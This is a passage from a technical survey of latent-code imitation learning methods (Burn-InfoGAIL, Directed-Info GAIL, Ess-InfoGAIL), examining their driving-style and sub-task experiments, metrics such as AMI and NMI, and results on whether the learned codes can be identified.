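| Style | Desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$ (m/s) | Minimum gap $d_{\min}$ (m) | Time gap $T$ (s) | Maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ and comfortable braking $b$ (m/s²) |
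|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 | 5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Tailgater | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Speeder | 30 | 5 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Aggressive | 30 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |

Each car's desired speed also varies a little at random, so two speeders don't drive identically. A separate set of rules determines when each car changes lanes.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer reused the track and the four styles. They used 960 demonstrations for training and 480 for validation, each lasting 5 seconds, or 50 time steps. At each step, the imitator received 51 numbers, including its speed, its position in the lane, and the distance and relative speed of surrounding cars. It was not given the style, but the researchers knew each expert's style and could check whether the codes matched.

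### Adjusted mutual information

They measure the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) introduced in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*. AMI starts from the mutual information $I(c;z)$ between the inferred code $c$ and the true style $z$. Mutual information does not depend on how the codes are named, so it can be computed without first deciding which code to call "speeder".

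Mutual information has a flaw as a score, because in a finite set of demonstrations even random codes will line up with the styles a little by accident. Vinh and colleagues work out the average size of this accident, $E$, over all random groupings with the same group sizes, and subtract it:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I(c;z)-E}{\sqrt{H(c)H(z)}-E}.$$

The score is 0 when the codes match the styles no better than chance and 1 when the two groupings are identical. On the validation demonstrations, the results were:

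| Method | Trained with style labels? | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 0.00 |
| InfoGAIL | No | 0.16 |
| VAE, then k-means | No | 0.24 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | No | 0.38 |
| VAE, then SVM | Yes | 0.22 |
| SVM | Yes | 0.95 |

Morton and Kochenderfer's earlier method is a variational autoencoder (VAE). One network compresses a demonstration into two numbers, and a second network predicts the driver's actions from those numbers and the state.

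Burn-InfoGAIL did best among the methods without labels, but its AMI of 0.38 is far below the maximum of 1. If the four styles are equally common and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong styles, an AMI of 0.38 corresponds to identifying about 74% of drivers correctly, 0.16 to about 57%, and 0.95 to 99%. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The network may confuse some styles more often than others, though. For example, a network could always separate the fast styles (speeder and aggressive) from the slow ones but pick at random between the two codes within each pair. It would identify only half the drivers correctly, yet its AMI would be about 0.50. Burn-InfoGAIL's score could therefore come from quite different mistakes, and the paper doesn't report which styles the network confused.

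The SVM's score of 0.95 shows that five seconds of driving contain enough information to identify nearly every style. The other methods therefore score low because nothing in their training makes them sort drivers by style rather than by something else.

When Morton and Kochenderfer plotted the pairs of numbers from their VAE, the four styles formed largely separate clusters. But they made that plot from simulations in which every car on the track had the same style, to avoid cases such as an aggressive driver stuck behind a passive one. In mixed traffic, fast drivers queue behind slow ones. By the formula above, an aggressive car following a passive one at a steady 10 m/s keeps a gap of about 3.5 metres, and a tailgater keeps about 3.9. This similarity may partly explain why even an SVM with labels scored only 0.22 on the VAE's output. Whatever the reason, the VAE had lost most of the information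 about style before k-means clustered its output.

One reason for caution about the comparison is that Kuefler and Kochenderfer used the true driving styles to choose a model. Burn-InfoGAIL trained without labels, but they picked the trained model with the highest AMI before scoring it on the validation set, and computing AMI requires the true styles. Someone with recordings of unlabelled drivers couldn't choose this way and might end up with a worse model.

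The other is the denominator of the AMI, which depends on how evenly a method uses its codes. Suppose the network that only separates fast from slow used two codes in total instead of four. Its codes would carry exactly as much information about the styles, but its AMI would rise from 0.50 to 0.71. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) show in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that this kind of dependence can change which method looks best. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone, which would give about 0.50 in both cases. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) recommend AMI mainly for groups of unequal size in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*. For large groups of equal size they prefer the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of items on which two groupings agree. The gap between 0.38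 and 0.95 remains despite these points, but the order of the methods in the middle of the table is less certain than it looks.

### The run without the entropy term

Kuefler and Kochenderfer also trained the model with $\lambda=0$, which removes the entropy term. $Q$ then predicted the code from the imitator's driving with perfect accuracy, but the AMI between the codes and the true styles was 0.

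$Q$ assigned the same code, number 3 in the paper's example, to every burn-in demonstration. The imitator then drove with code 3, and $Q$ predicted code 3 from the result with probability 1, so the style term was $-\ln 1=0$, its lowest possible value. A code that never varies has zero entropy, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so the codes contained no information about the drivers.

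With $\lambda=500$, this solution incurs a large penalty. Using one code rather than all four equally often adds $500\times1.39$, or about 693, while a $Q$ that gives all four codes equal probability has a style term of 1.39. In these runs, accuracy and AMI rose during training.

The accuracy in this experiment measures only whether $Q$ gives the same output as it did earlier. A researcher who saw the perfect accuracy but not the AMI could easily have reported that the model had discovered a driving style and could recognise it without error.

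The entropy term prevents the collapse to a single code, but, as in InfoGAIL, training still rewards recognisable codes whatever they represent. Suppose $Q$ sorted the cars by the lane they were in at the end of the burn-in, and the imitator learned to stay in that lane. $Q$ could recover the code perfectly from the distance to the edge of the road. If the lanes were equally busy, the entropy would be high too. The AMI with driving style would still be near 0 if drivers of every style used every lane. Nothing in training would show this, so it could be detected only by comparing the codes with the true styles.

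### Thirty seconds of driving

Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested whether a code inferred from a driver's past driving predicts their future driving. From 1,000 starting points, they let each imitator drive for 30 seconds and measured how far its speed and position departed from the expert's. Burn-InfoGAIL had the lowest error over the longest period.

Plain GAIL, with no code, kept to the driver's style for about 10 seconds before drifting toward an average speed. The researchers suggest it kept the style at first because GAIL discourages the car from moving away from its starting speed. That speed is part of the state, so for a while the state conveys the driver's style, as a code would.

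The VAE kept almost as close to the right speed as Burn-InfoGAIL but spent 75.6% of its time steps off the road, which is typical of methods based on behaviour cloning. Burn-InfoGAIL was off the road for 7.4% and in collision for 6.1%. InfoGAIL left the road less (3.3%) but collided more (9.9%), and it drove backwards for 12.6% of the time. The AAMAS 2018 version of the paper has the same figures as the 2017 preprint, and adds that the experts' rates of leaving the road, colliding and driving backwards were negligible. A style code can't explain these failures, since even the best imitator often did things its experts almost never did.

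### What a style explains about one action

Because the experts follow a formula, we can work out exactly what their style contributes to an action. Take a car travelling at 12 m/s, first on an open road and then 20 metres behind a car going at the same speed. With Morton and Kochenderfer's settings, the accelerations in m/s² are:

| Style | Open road | 20 m behind another car |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | −1.07 | −2.76 |
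| Tailgater | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Speeder | 4.87 | −3.58 |
| Aggressive | 4.87 | 4.67 |

Speeders and aggressive drivers behave the same way on the open road, so the difference in style explains nothing there, just as InfoGAIL's codes explain nothing on an open straight. The two styles differ greatly behind another car, where speeders brake and aggressive drivers accelerate hard.

"It braked because it is a speeder" is still only part of the explanation. The driver's style determines how large a gap it wants, but whether it brakes also depends on the actual gap. At 12 m/s, a speeder wants a gap of 26 metres, and this one brakes because it has only 20. With a gap of 40 metres, it would accelerate at 2.76 m/s² from the same speed.

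Kuefler and Kochenderfer compared whole runs of the imitator instead of comparing its single actions in this way. They ran it ten times with each code, always starting from the same scene. With one code, which they took to be aggressive, the car travelled farthest and changed lanes more often. With another, which they took to be passive, it stayed closest to the start. The other two codes fell in between. This shows that the code changes how the imitator drives over a whole run, but not that the imitator brakes at the same gap as the expert.

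The style of these simulated experts is a few numbers in a program that cause their behaviour and that a researcher can change. A human driver may follow closely when late for work and hang back with a child in the car, and no one has a list of true human styles against which to compute an AMI. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained other variants of GAIL on 45 minutes of recorded human driving on a Los Angeles highway, but their test of driving styles used the four kinds of simulated driver.

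## Directed-Info GAIL: a latent code that changes during a demonstration

InfoGAIL and Burn-InfoGAIL keep one code for a whole run. This works for a driving style, but during a single journey a driver also switches between sub-tasks such as keeping to a lane, changing lanes, turning and braking, in an order that depends on the destination and the traffic. *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives the imitator a code for every time step, so that each code can represent the sub-task the expert is performing at that moment. The boundaries between sub-tasks aren't labelled in the demonstrations, so the method has to find them too.

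In Circle-World, the simplest test of Directed-Info GAIL, the expert draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it anticlockwise. The state is only the current position, and the action is the direction of movement. At the top of the circle, the expert goes right on the first pass and left on the second. An imitator with one fixed code per run can't reliably copy this, because it receives the same state and code both times and so has the same probability of going right on each pass. At best, when that probability is 0.5, it chooses the correct direction on both passes in a quarter of runs.

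### Why mutual information needs the future

Let $c_t$ be the code at step $t$, $c_{1:t-1}$ the codes before it, and $\tau$ the whole run. If we apply InfoGAIL's mutual-information reward to a sequence of codes, the posterior network becomes $Q(c_t|c_{1:t-1},\tau)$, which can predict the code for step $t$ only after the run ends.

In InfoGAIL, the posterior network $Q$ could read the whole run without harm, because the code is drawn at random and $Q$ only has to recognise it. In Directed-Info GAIL, the code changes during the run, and $Q$ has to choose the next one as the run unfolds. For example, a driver who slows down near a junction may be about to turn or about to park. Anyone with the full recording can label the slowing correctly afterwards, but $Q$ has to choose a code while the imitator is slowing down, without access to what happens next.

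### Directed information

Sharma and colleagues replaced mutual information with directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990. For comparison, the mutual information between a run and its codes is

$$I(\tau;c)=H(c)-\sum_t H(c_t|c_{1:t-1},\tau),$$

and the directed information from the run to the codes is

$$I(\tau\to c)=H(c)-\sum_t H(c_t|c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t}).$$

Directed information differs from mutual information only in that it uses $\tau_{1:t}$, which contains the states up to $s_t$ and the actions up to $a_{t-1}$, instead of the whole trajectory. Seeing the rest of the trajectory never raises the average uncertainty about the code, so directed information is at most equal to mutual information.

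Suppose a driver slows at step 1 and then either turns or parks at step 2, each half the time, and the code at both steps represents the driver's plan. The second code repeats the first, so $H(c)=\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The full recording shows the plan, so the mutual information is also 0.69. If nothing at step 1 indicates the plan, the uncertainty about $c_1$ is still 0.69, and the directed information is $0.69-0.69=0$. If drivers park whenever there is a free space beside them and turn otherwise, and the state includes the free space, the directed information rises to 0.69.

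A code can therefore describe what the driver is visibly doing or what the situation requires, but encoding a plan before there is any sign of it adds no directed information.

Substituting $Q$ for the true posterior, as in InfoGAIL, gives a lower bound:

$$L_{DI}(\pi,Q)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c_t|c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t})]+H(c)\;\le\;I(\tau\to c).$$

In practice, Sharma and colleagues leave out $H(c)$. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, object that this makes the bound trivial, because the remaining sum is never positive and directed information is never negative. The omission matters less for training the policy. The network that produces the code sequences is fixed by then, so $H(c)$ is constant and doesn't affect which policy scores best.

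### Two stages of training

The first stage uses only the demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues train a variational autoencoder with two parts. The encoder, which is $Q$, takes the current state and the previous code and gives a probability for each value of the current code. The decoder takes the state and the code and predicts the expert's action. The loss is

$$L_{VAE}=\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi(a_t|s_t,c_t)]+D_{KL}\big(Q(c_t|s_t,c_{t-1})\,\|\,p(c_t|c_{1:t-1})\big)\Big).$$

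The first term is the loss of behaviour cloning with the code as an extra input. The second keeps the codes close to a prior $p$, an assumed distribution over which code comes next. In Circle-World the first term also discourages the collapse to a single code that occurred in Burn-InfoGAIL, since one code can't predict two opposite actions at the same position.

The second stage is adversarial:

1. Apply $Q$ to the demonstrations to get sequences of codes.
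2. Run the imitator in the simulator with codes from these sequences.
3. Adjust the discriminator as in GAIL.
4. Adjust the policy to earn the reward $-\log D(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_1\log Q(c_t|s_t,c_{t-1})$.

$Q$ stays fixed throughout this stage. The second part of the reward encourages the policy to reach states in which $Q$ would have output the codes the policy received. This part had a small weight, from 0.001 on the Walker robot to 0.1 on a grid.

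Adversarial training can therefore improve how the imitator carries out a sub-task, but the sub-tasks themselves come from a form of behaviour cloning, so errors in $Q$'s choices of code can still compound. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal criticise the separation of the two stages because the network that chooses the codes can't adapt to the policy that acts on them. *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism.

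### Codes as reusable sub-policies

The policy under one code resembles an option in reinforcement learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as policies that an agent follows for a period of time, so that it can choose "walk to the door" as well as single steps. An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy, and a probability $\beta$ of stopping in each state.

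Directed-Info GAIL combines stopping and choosing into one distribution over the next code. If every option can start anywhere, Jing and colleagues write this distribution as

$$P(c_t=o\,|\,s_t,c_{t-1}=o')=\beta_{o'}(s_t)\,\pi_O(o|s_t)+\big(1-\beta_{o'}(s_t)\big)\mathbf{1}[o=o'],$$

where $\pi_O$ chooses a new option after the old one stops, and $\mathbf{1}[o=o']$ is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hopping robot is in the air, the "mid-air" option has a 0.2 chance of stopping, and "landing" always follows it. The next code is then "mid-air" with probability 0.8 and "landing" with probability 0.2.

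Sharma and colleagues show that their first-stage loss matches the objective of an earlier method for learning options from demonstrations. In their second stage, GAIL's discriminator replaces the part that predicts actions.

One advantage of options is that they can be recombined. In Circle-World, the researchers replaced the network that chooses the codes and made the imitator draw the anticlockwise circle first, an order that never occurred in the demonstrations. Like changing the code in InfoGAIL, this also directly tests the codes' influence, and shows that the codes control the direction in which the imitator draws.

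### Rooms, pendulums and legs

The next test used a 15-by-11 grid with four rooms joined by corridors. The agent started at a random place and had to reach an apple in one of the rooms by the shortest path. One of the four codes took the agent from the top-left room to the bottom-right and from the top-right to the bottom-left, and another took it the opposite way. The imitator reached apples in different rooms by switching between codes. The codes identify parts of a route but don't represent the apple's position, which is the reason for taking that route.

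On Pendulum, a swinging rod that the agent must bring upright, one code covered states with high speed, a second covered slow states near the target, and a third covered the rest. On the legged robots Hopper and Walker, the code changed roughly in time with the gait, with separate codes for jumping, mid-air and landing. The researchers chose these names after looking at the robot's movements under each code. They also tried eight codes on Hopper instead of four and found similar though not identical phases, which they judged from plots, without a score such as the AMI.

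The returns measure how well the imitator did each task. These are means and standard deviations over 300 episodes:

| Task | GAIL | First stage only | Directed-Info GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −121 ± 94 | −143 ± 96 | −125 ± 104 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1000 ± 15 | 219 ± 8 | 1000 ± 15 |
| Hopper | 3623 ± 51 | 499 ± 86 | 3662 ± 22 |
| Walker | 4858 ± 302 | 1550 ± 794 | 5084 ± 356 |

Sharma and colleagues describe their method as comparable to GAIL, which is fair because the differences on Hopper and Walker are smaller than GAIL's own spread between episodes. However, that spread doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The gain over the first stage is much larger, as one would expect if behaviour cloning suffers from compounding errors.

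Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, however, found that Directed-Info GAIL did worse than plain GAIL on Hopper, Walker and AntPusher, a task in which a four-legged robot has to push a box aside to enter a room. They ran the original code and trained each method three times. They attribute the result to the fixed network that chooses the codes. A variant of their own method that kept GAIL's objective but trained both levels together did better than Directed-Info GAIL, which supports their explanation.

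They also removed the directed-information term from their full method, and the return fell from 3502 to 1841 on Hopper, from 4354 to 3951 on Walker and from 114 to 82 on AntPusher. Only the drop on Hopper is clearly larger than the variation between runs, so this is limited evidence that directed information itself improves control.

### Correct phases and a robot that can't grasp

In another task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, with both in random positions. From 500 demonstrations, Directed-Info GAIL correctly separated picking from placing, but its policy failed at the task. The arm reached the object and repeatedly tried to grasp it without success. Plain GAIL failed in the same way.

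Sharma and colleagues then added a supervised loss, which penalises the distance between the imitator's action and the expert's in recorded states. Over 100 episodes, with returns closer to zero being better, the results were:

| Method | Without supervised loss | With supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −13.29 ± 5.84 | −12.05 ± 4.94 |
| Directed-Info GAIL | −11.74 ± 5.87 | −9.47 ± 4.84 |

They believe that these returns understate the improvement, because the task's reward penalises a robot more for grasping the object and then moving it the wrong way than for never grasping it. In their videos, the version with codes succeeded much more often, while GAIL with the same loss often closed the gripper too early or not at all. They attribute this to the code helping the policy distinguish the states just before and just after a grasp, which look almost the same.

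Correct labels on the expert's recordings are therefore no evidence that the imitator can do what the labels describe, because $Q$ produces the labels and a different network chooses the actions. On Hopper, the return rose from 499 to 3662 without any change to $Q$, which is also consistent with this.

### Semicircles or circles

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues report that they had to add a term to the first-stage loss for Circle-World because the two codes otherwise split the path into semicircles. With the added term, one code covered the clockwise circle and the other the anticlockwise circle.

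To see how semicircles can fit the data, suppose the path starts at the bottom of the circle and the network divides it into left and right halves. Two codes can then label the four strokes in either of these ways:

| Stroke | Semicircle codes | Full-circle codes |
|---|---|---|
| Up the left side (clockwise) | 1 | 1 |
| Down the right side (clockwise) | 2 | 1 |
| Up the right side (anticlockwise) | 1 | 2 |
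| Down the left side (anticlockwise) | 2 | 2 |

The semicircle codes mean "up" and "down", and the full-circle codes mean "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". The position and the code together determine the expert's direction under either labelling, except at the top and bottom, where the semicircles meet. A network can therefore predict the actions about equally well with either labelling.

The extra term penalises switching. When every step has one definite code, it equals the number of changes:

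$$L_s=\sum_t\mathbf{1}[c_t\neq c_{t-1}].$$

Each step adds 0 to the penalty if the code stays the same and 1 if it changes. The semicircle labelling changes the code three times and the full-circle labelling changes it once, so the full-circle labelling has the lower penalty, although the demonstrations are the same.

Sharma and colleagues call the semicircles a valid solution that doesn't match the intuitive one, and they recommend such terms to steer the codes toward human notions of a sub-task. But this means that codes that come out as "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" partly reflect the designer's preference. A person drawing the same path might well think of it as upstrokes and downstrokes, and a record of positions and directions wouldn't show which division they had in mind.

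The adversarial stage can't distinguish the two labellings either, because both produce the same path and the discriminator never receives the code. Jing and colleagues call this problem solution ambiguity. They prove that a joint distribution over states, actions, current options and previous options determines the policy uniquely, and they train a discriminator on all four. But the recordings contain no options, so their method fills in the most probable sequence under the imitator's current policy. If the imitator had learned upstrokes and downstrokes as its options, the method would tend to label the expert's recordings that way too.

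The same difficulty arises with data other than circles. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that a model can reproduce demonstrations perfectly with one skill per demonstration or a new skill at every step. They trained two models on sequences built from blocks of three yellow, three blue or three green frames. The first was trained only to fit the data, and the second also to keep the description of the sequence short. The models' losses were nearly equal, at 2868 ± 43 and 2838 ± 19, but 87% of the boundaries the first model found were correct, compared with 99% for the second.

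The gap was much wider on a grid where an agent collected objects in order. The models trained only to fit the data reproduced the demonstrations, but they ended a skill at almost every step, so only 19% of their boundaries fell between one object and the next. The models trained with the penalty on description length placed 90% of their boundaries there.

Jiang and colleagues measure description length as the average number of segments times the entropy of the codes that begin them. In Circle-World, this is $4\times0.69$, or about 2.77, for the semicircles and $2\times0.69$, or about 1.39, for the full circles, so their penalty would also favor the full circles. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) likewise uses compression to merge short segments into longer skills. Jiang and colleagues' penalty is meant to find skills that help an agent learn new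 tasks quickly, and these may not be the units in which the expert thought.

### What a phase explains about one action

Explaining an action by its phase avoids the circularity of InfoGAIL, because $Q$ produces the code from the current state and the previous code before the action happens. How much the code explains depends on what the state leaves out. At the top of the circle in Circle-World, right and left are equally likely given the position alone. A full-circle code removes that uncertainty, so it adds 0.69 nats of information about the action.

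The code is useful there because the state is only a position, and $c_{t-1}$ records the direction of travel. In InfoGAIL's test with circles, the state was the agent's last five positions, which already show the direction, so the same code would add almost no information about the next action.

Hopper and Walker are closer to this second case. Their experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which normally choose an action from the current state alone. For such an expert, the phase adds no information about the action once the full state is known. When Sharma and colleagues plotted Hopper's eleven-dimensional states in two dimensions, different codes occupied different regions. The phase is therefore mostly a coarse description of the state. It can still help a human observer, who can't take in eleven numbers at a glance but can guess from the word "landing" that the leg will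 absorb an impact.

Suppose the robot pushes hard with its knee in one landing state and gently in another. Both states have the same code, so the code can't explain the difference. The cause might be the robot's speed, the angle of its leg or its height above the ground, and it takes a feature-importance method to find out which.

Such a method would also have to account for the code. A feature can affect the action directly, through $\pi(a|s,c)$, or indirectly, by making $Q$ switch to another code. If height matters only because $Q$ uses it to determine when landing begins, a test that varies height while holding the code fixed would assign height zero importance, even though the robot would act differently at another height.

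## Ess-InfoGAIL and Triple-GAIL: using labels to fix what the codes mean

Directed-Info GAIL needed an added penalty to divide its path into full circles instead of semicircles, because both divisions fitted the demonstrations. Ess-InfoGAIL and Triple-GAIL use labels to make this kind of choice. A person labels some or all of the demonstrations with the behaviour they show, and training ties each code to one label.

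Without labels, the codes are not identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine what each one stands for. Several changes to the codes leave GAIL's score $V$ unchanged. If the codes are equally likely, swapping codes 1 and 2 in both the policy and the posterior network also leaves InfoGAIL's full objective unchanged, and six codes can be numbered in 720 ways. Merging the codes into a single policy can produce the same state-action distribution, and so can splitting "passes on the left" into two codes that both pass on the left. InfoGAIL's mutual-information reward discourages merging and codes that behave identically, but it still allows a split along any visible difference, such as passing on the left quickly or slowly.

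### An impossibility theorem for unlabelled data

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) examined methods that try to recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as an object's shape and position in a picture. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation.

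Suppose each driver has two independent traits, a preferred speed $z_1$ and a preferred gap $z_2$, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two new traits:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normal, with the same mean and standard deviation. For any model that produces driving from $z$, a second model can compute $z$ from $u$ and produce exactly the same driving, so we can't tell from the recordings which pair of traits is the real one. But if a driver's preferred speed rises by one unit and the preferred gap stays the same, both $u_1$ and $u_2$ rise by 0.71, so a representation that is disentangled for one model is completely entangled for the other.

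Locatello and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. The factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new number depend on every old one but keep the distribution the same. They expect a similar result for factors that aren't independent. The theorem applies to methods that have to work for arbitrary models of the data, so a method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions (its inductive biases) suit the data.

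They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. No score they could compute without labels reliably identified the good models. Burn-InfoGAIL has the same difficulty, since its designers used the true driving styles to choose a model.

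### What carries over to a discrete code

Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) cite this theorem in *Ess-InfoGAIL* as a reason to regard unsupervised methods such as InfoGAIL as unreliable. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover InfoGAIL's discrete code, which is a single variable without a density. A code with $K$ equally likely values can only be renumbered, not rotated. Codes made of several continuous numbers can be transformed in more ways. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), for example, describes its basic units of movement as identifiable only up to an invertible transformation.

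Discrete codes have a different problem, because the same mixture can be split into components in more than one way. Suppose drivers pass on the left 50% of the time. With two equally likely codes, the probabilities of passing on the left could be 1 and 0, 0.95 and 0.05, or 0.7 and 0.3, and the average would be 0.5 in every case.

Demonstrations contain more information than this average. Suppose each recording shows one driver overtaking twice, and that the two choices are independent once we know the driver's code. If the codes pass on the left with probabilities $0.5+\delta$ and $0.5-\delta$, the chance of seeing two passes on the left is

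$$\tfrac12(0.5+\delta)^2+\tfrac12(0.5-\delta)^2=0.25+\delta^2.$$

This is 0.25 for drivers who toss a coin and about 0.45 for codes with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. The recordings therefore determine $\delta$ up to its sign, and the sign only affects which code we call 1. InfoGAIL can't use this information because its discriminator and posterior network receive one state-action pair at a time.

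Locatello and colleagues name temporal structure, interaction and knowing which examples belong together as promising ways around their theorem. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves a result that uses the last of these. The recordings include successive observations and the demonstrator's identity, but not the actions. Data from one demonstrator is not enough in general to recover the actions, but data from several identifies the actions and their effects, up to renumbering, if the number of actions is known, each action has the same effect whoever takes it, and the demonstrators differ enough in how often they take each one. A few labelled actions are then enough to determine which number corresponds to which action.

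With two actions, "enough" requires one demonstrator who always takes the first and another who always takes the second. Suppose instead that two drivers both mix definite left turns with definite right turns, so that one ends up on the left-hand road 80% of the time and the other 30%. Schur's criterion selects the least extreme actions that fit the data. It would report one action that leads left 80% of the time and another that leads left 30%, with the first driver always taking one and the second always taking the other.

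A code can also change meaning between states, such as "left" in one and "right" in another (Lachapelle, 2025, *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*). In driving, code 1 might mean taking the inside lane on a bend and overtaking on the left, or taking the inside lane and overtaking on the right. If the car's state when overtaking contains no information about the bend, InfoGAIL's objective doesn't distinguish these pairings, even if real drivers follow only one of them.

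Lachapelle also studies hidden actions, and proves that a discrete code keeps one meaning everywhere under three conditions:

- each action's effect changes continuously with the state;
- different actions always have different effects;
- the states in which the expert takes a given action form one connected region.

If the regions for any two actions also overlap, different actions get different codes. The overlap condition fails when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The next state is then predictable without the code, so the code may contain no information.

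Both proofs are about recordings that lack actions, but GAIL's recordings include actions and lack style labels. Applying Schur's result to styles would require recordings labeled with the driver's identity, and the drivers would have to use the same styles in different proportions.

### A 90/10 mixture

InfoGAIL's fixed code probabilities cause another problem when some behaviours are rare. Fu and colleagues give the example of human movement, which contains much more walking than jumping. Suppose a set of recordings is 90% walking and 10% jumping, and the designer gives each of two codes a probability of 0.5.

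If code 1 produces only walking, code 2 has to produce walking 80% of the time to match the recordings, because $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.8=0.9$. Whether the agent walks or jumps therefore gives little information about the code. The uncertainty about the behaviour is 0.325 when the code is unknown and 0.250 when it is known, so the mutual information is only 0.075.

If the codes also differ in walking speed, code 1 could cover the faster walking (50% of the recordings), and code 2 the slower walking (40%) and all the jumping (10%). The mixture still matches the recordings, but every moment of movement now identifies its code, so the mutual information reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. InfoGAIL's reward therefore favours codes that split walking, the majority behaviour, and leave jumping in the same code as slow walking.

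Changing the code probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 removes this pressure. Separate codes for walking and jumping then have a mutual information of 0.325, the maximum for these probabilities. But one code for the slowest tenth of the recordings and another for the rest would also reach 0.325. A few labels help because the right proportions alone don't determine which tenth the rare code should cover.

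### How Ess-InfoGAIL combines a few labels with learned proportions

Ess-InfoGAIL gives the imitator a discrete code $c$ for the skill and a continuous code $\epsilon$ for variation within a skill, such as the size of a circle. Its objective is

$$\min_{\pi,Q,Q_\epsilon,p(c)}\max_D\;V(\pi,D)-H(\pi)-\lambda_1L_I(\pi,Q_\epsilon)-\lambda_2L_{IS}(\pi,Q)-\lambda_3L_{RIM}(Q,p(c)).$$

$L_I$ is InfoGAIL's mutual-information bound, applied to $\epsilon$. The labels enter through $L_{IS}$:

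$$L_{IS}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\log Q(y|s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{imitator}}[\log Q(c|s,a)]+H(y)+H(c).$$

The first average trains $Q$ to predict the label $y$ of the expert's labelled pairs. The second rewards the policy when $Q$ correctly predicts its code. In InfoGAIL, $Q$ learns from the imitator, so a code can end up standing for any behaviour that lets $Q$ identify it. Here the labelled demonstrations determine which behaviour each code stands for, so the policy is rewarded under the jumping code only when it produces pairs that resemble labelled jumps.

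The code probabilities $p(c)$ also change during training. If the imitator jumps half the time and the expert a tenth of the time, the discriminator's output rises on the jumping pairs, and lowering the probability of the jumping code reduces $V$. Calculating how much to lower it requires a code that varies smoothly with its probability, which an ordinary random draw doesn't provide. Fu and colleagues instead use the Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which adds a random number to each $\log p_i$, then gives a value near 1 to the largest sum and near 0 to the others. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second code has the largest sum in one draw out of ten.

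The last term uses the unlabelled demonstrations:

$$L_{RIM}=-\frac1N\sum_iH\big(Q(\cdot|s_i,a_i)\big)-D_{KL}\big(\bar Q\,\|\,p(c)\big)-R.$$

It encourages $Q$ to classify each unlabelled pair with confidence and to keep its average predictions $\bar Q$ close to the learned proportions $p(c)$. $R$ penalizes large network weights.

### Results against InfoGAIL

Fu and colleagues trained one expert policy for each behaviour, then mixed the demonstrations in unequal amounts. The agent in the 2D task traces one of four circular paths. The Reacher and Pusher arms have six possible targets, and the researchers removed the target from the state. The two walking robots run forwards, run backwards or balance. The most common behaviour was 20 times as frequent as the rarest in the 2D task and 100 times as frequent in the other tasks.

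A separate classifier identified the behaviour that the imitator produced under each code. The researchers then measured the match with normalised mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 to 1 like AMI but has no correction for chance:

| Task | Labelled share | InfoGAIL | Learned proportions, no labels | All demonstrations labelled (ACGAIL) | Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D paths | 1% | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.910 |
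| Reacher | 0.5% | 0.301 | 0.311 | 0.537 | 0.662 |
| Pusher | 1% | 0.604 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Walker-2D | 1% | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.658 | 0.755 |
| Humanoid | 2% | 0.550 | 0.503 | 0.544 | 0.696 |

Most of the gain comes from the labels. Averaged over the five tasks, InfoGAIL and the version that learns the proportions without labels both score 0.57. Ess-InfoGAIL scores 0.75 without the Gumbel-Softmax draws and 0.79 with them. This agrees with the 90/10 example, in which correct proportions alone weren't enough to select the right division.

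ACGAIL averages only 0.66, even though it trains an extra classifier on labels for every demonstration. Fu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between behaviours in the demonstrations harmed this classifier. Their own small labelled set contained equal amounts of each behaviour, so the labelled share understates the work of building such a set from ordinary recordings. On Reacher, each of the two rarest behaviours made up about 0.45% of the unlabelled demonstrations, so a person labelling at random would look through more than 200 on average to find one example of a given rare behaviour.

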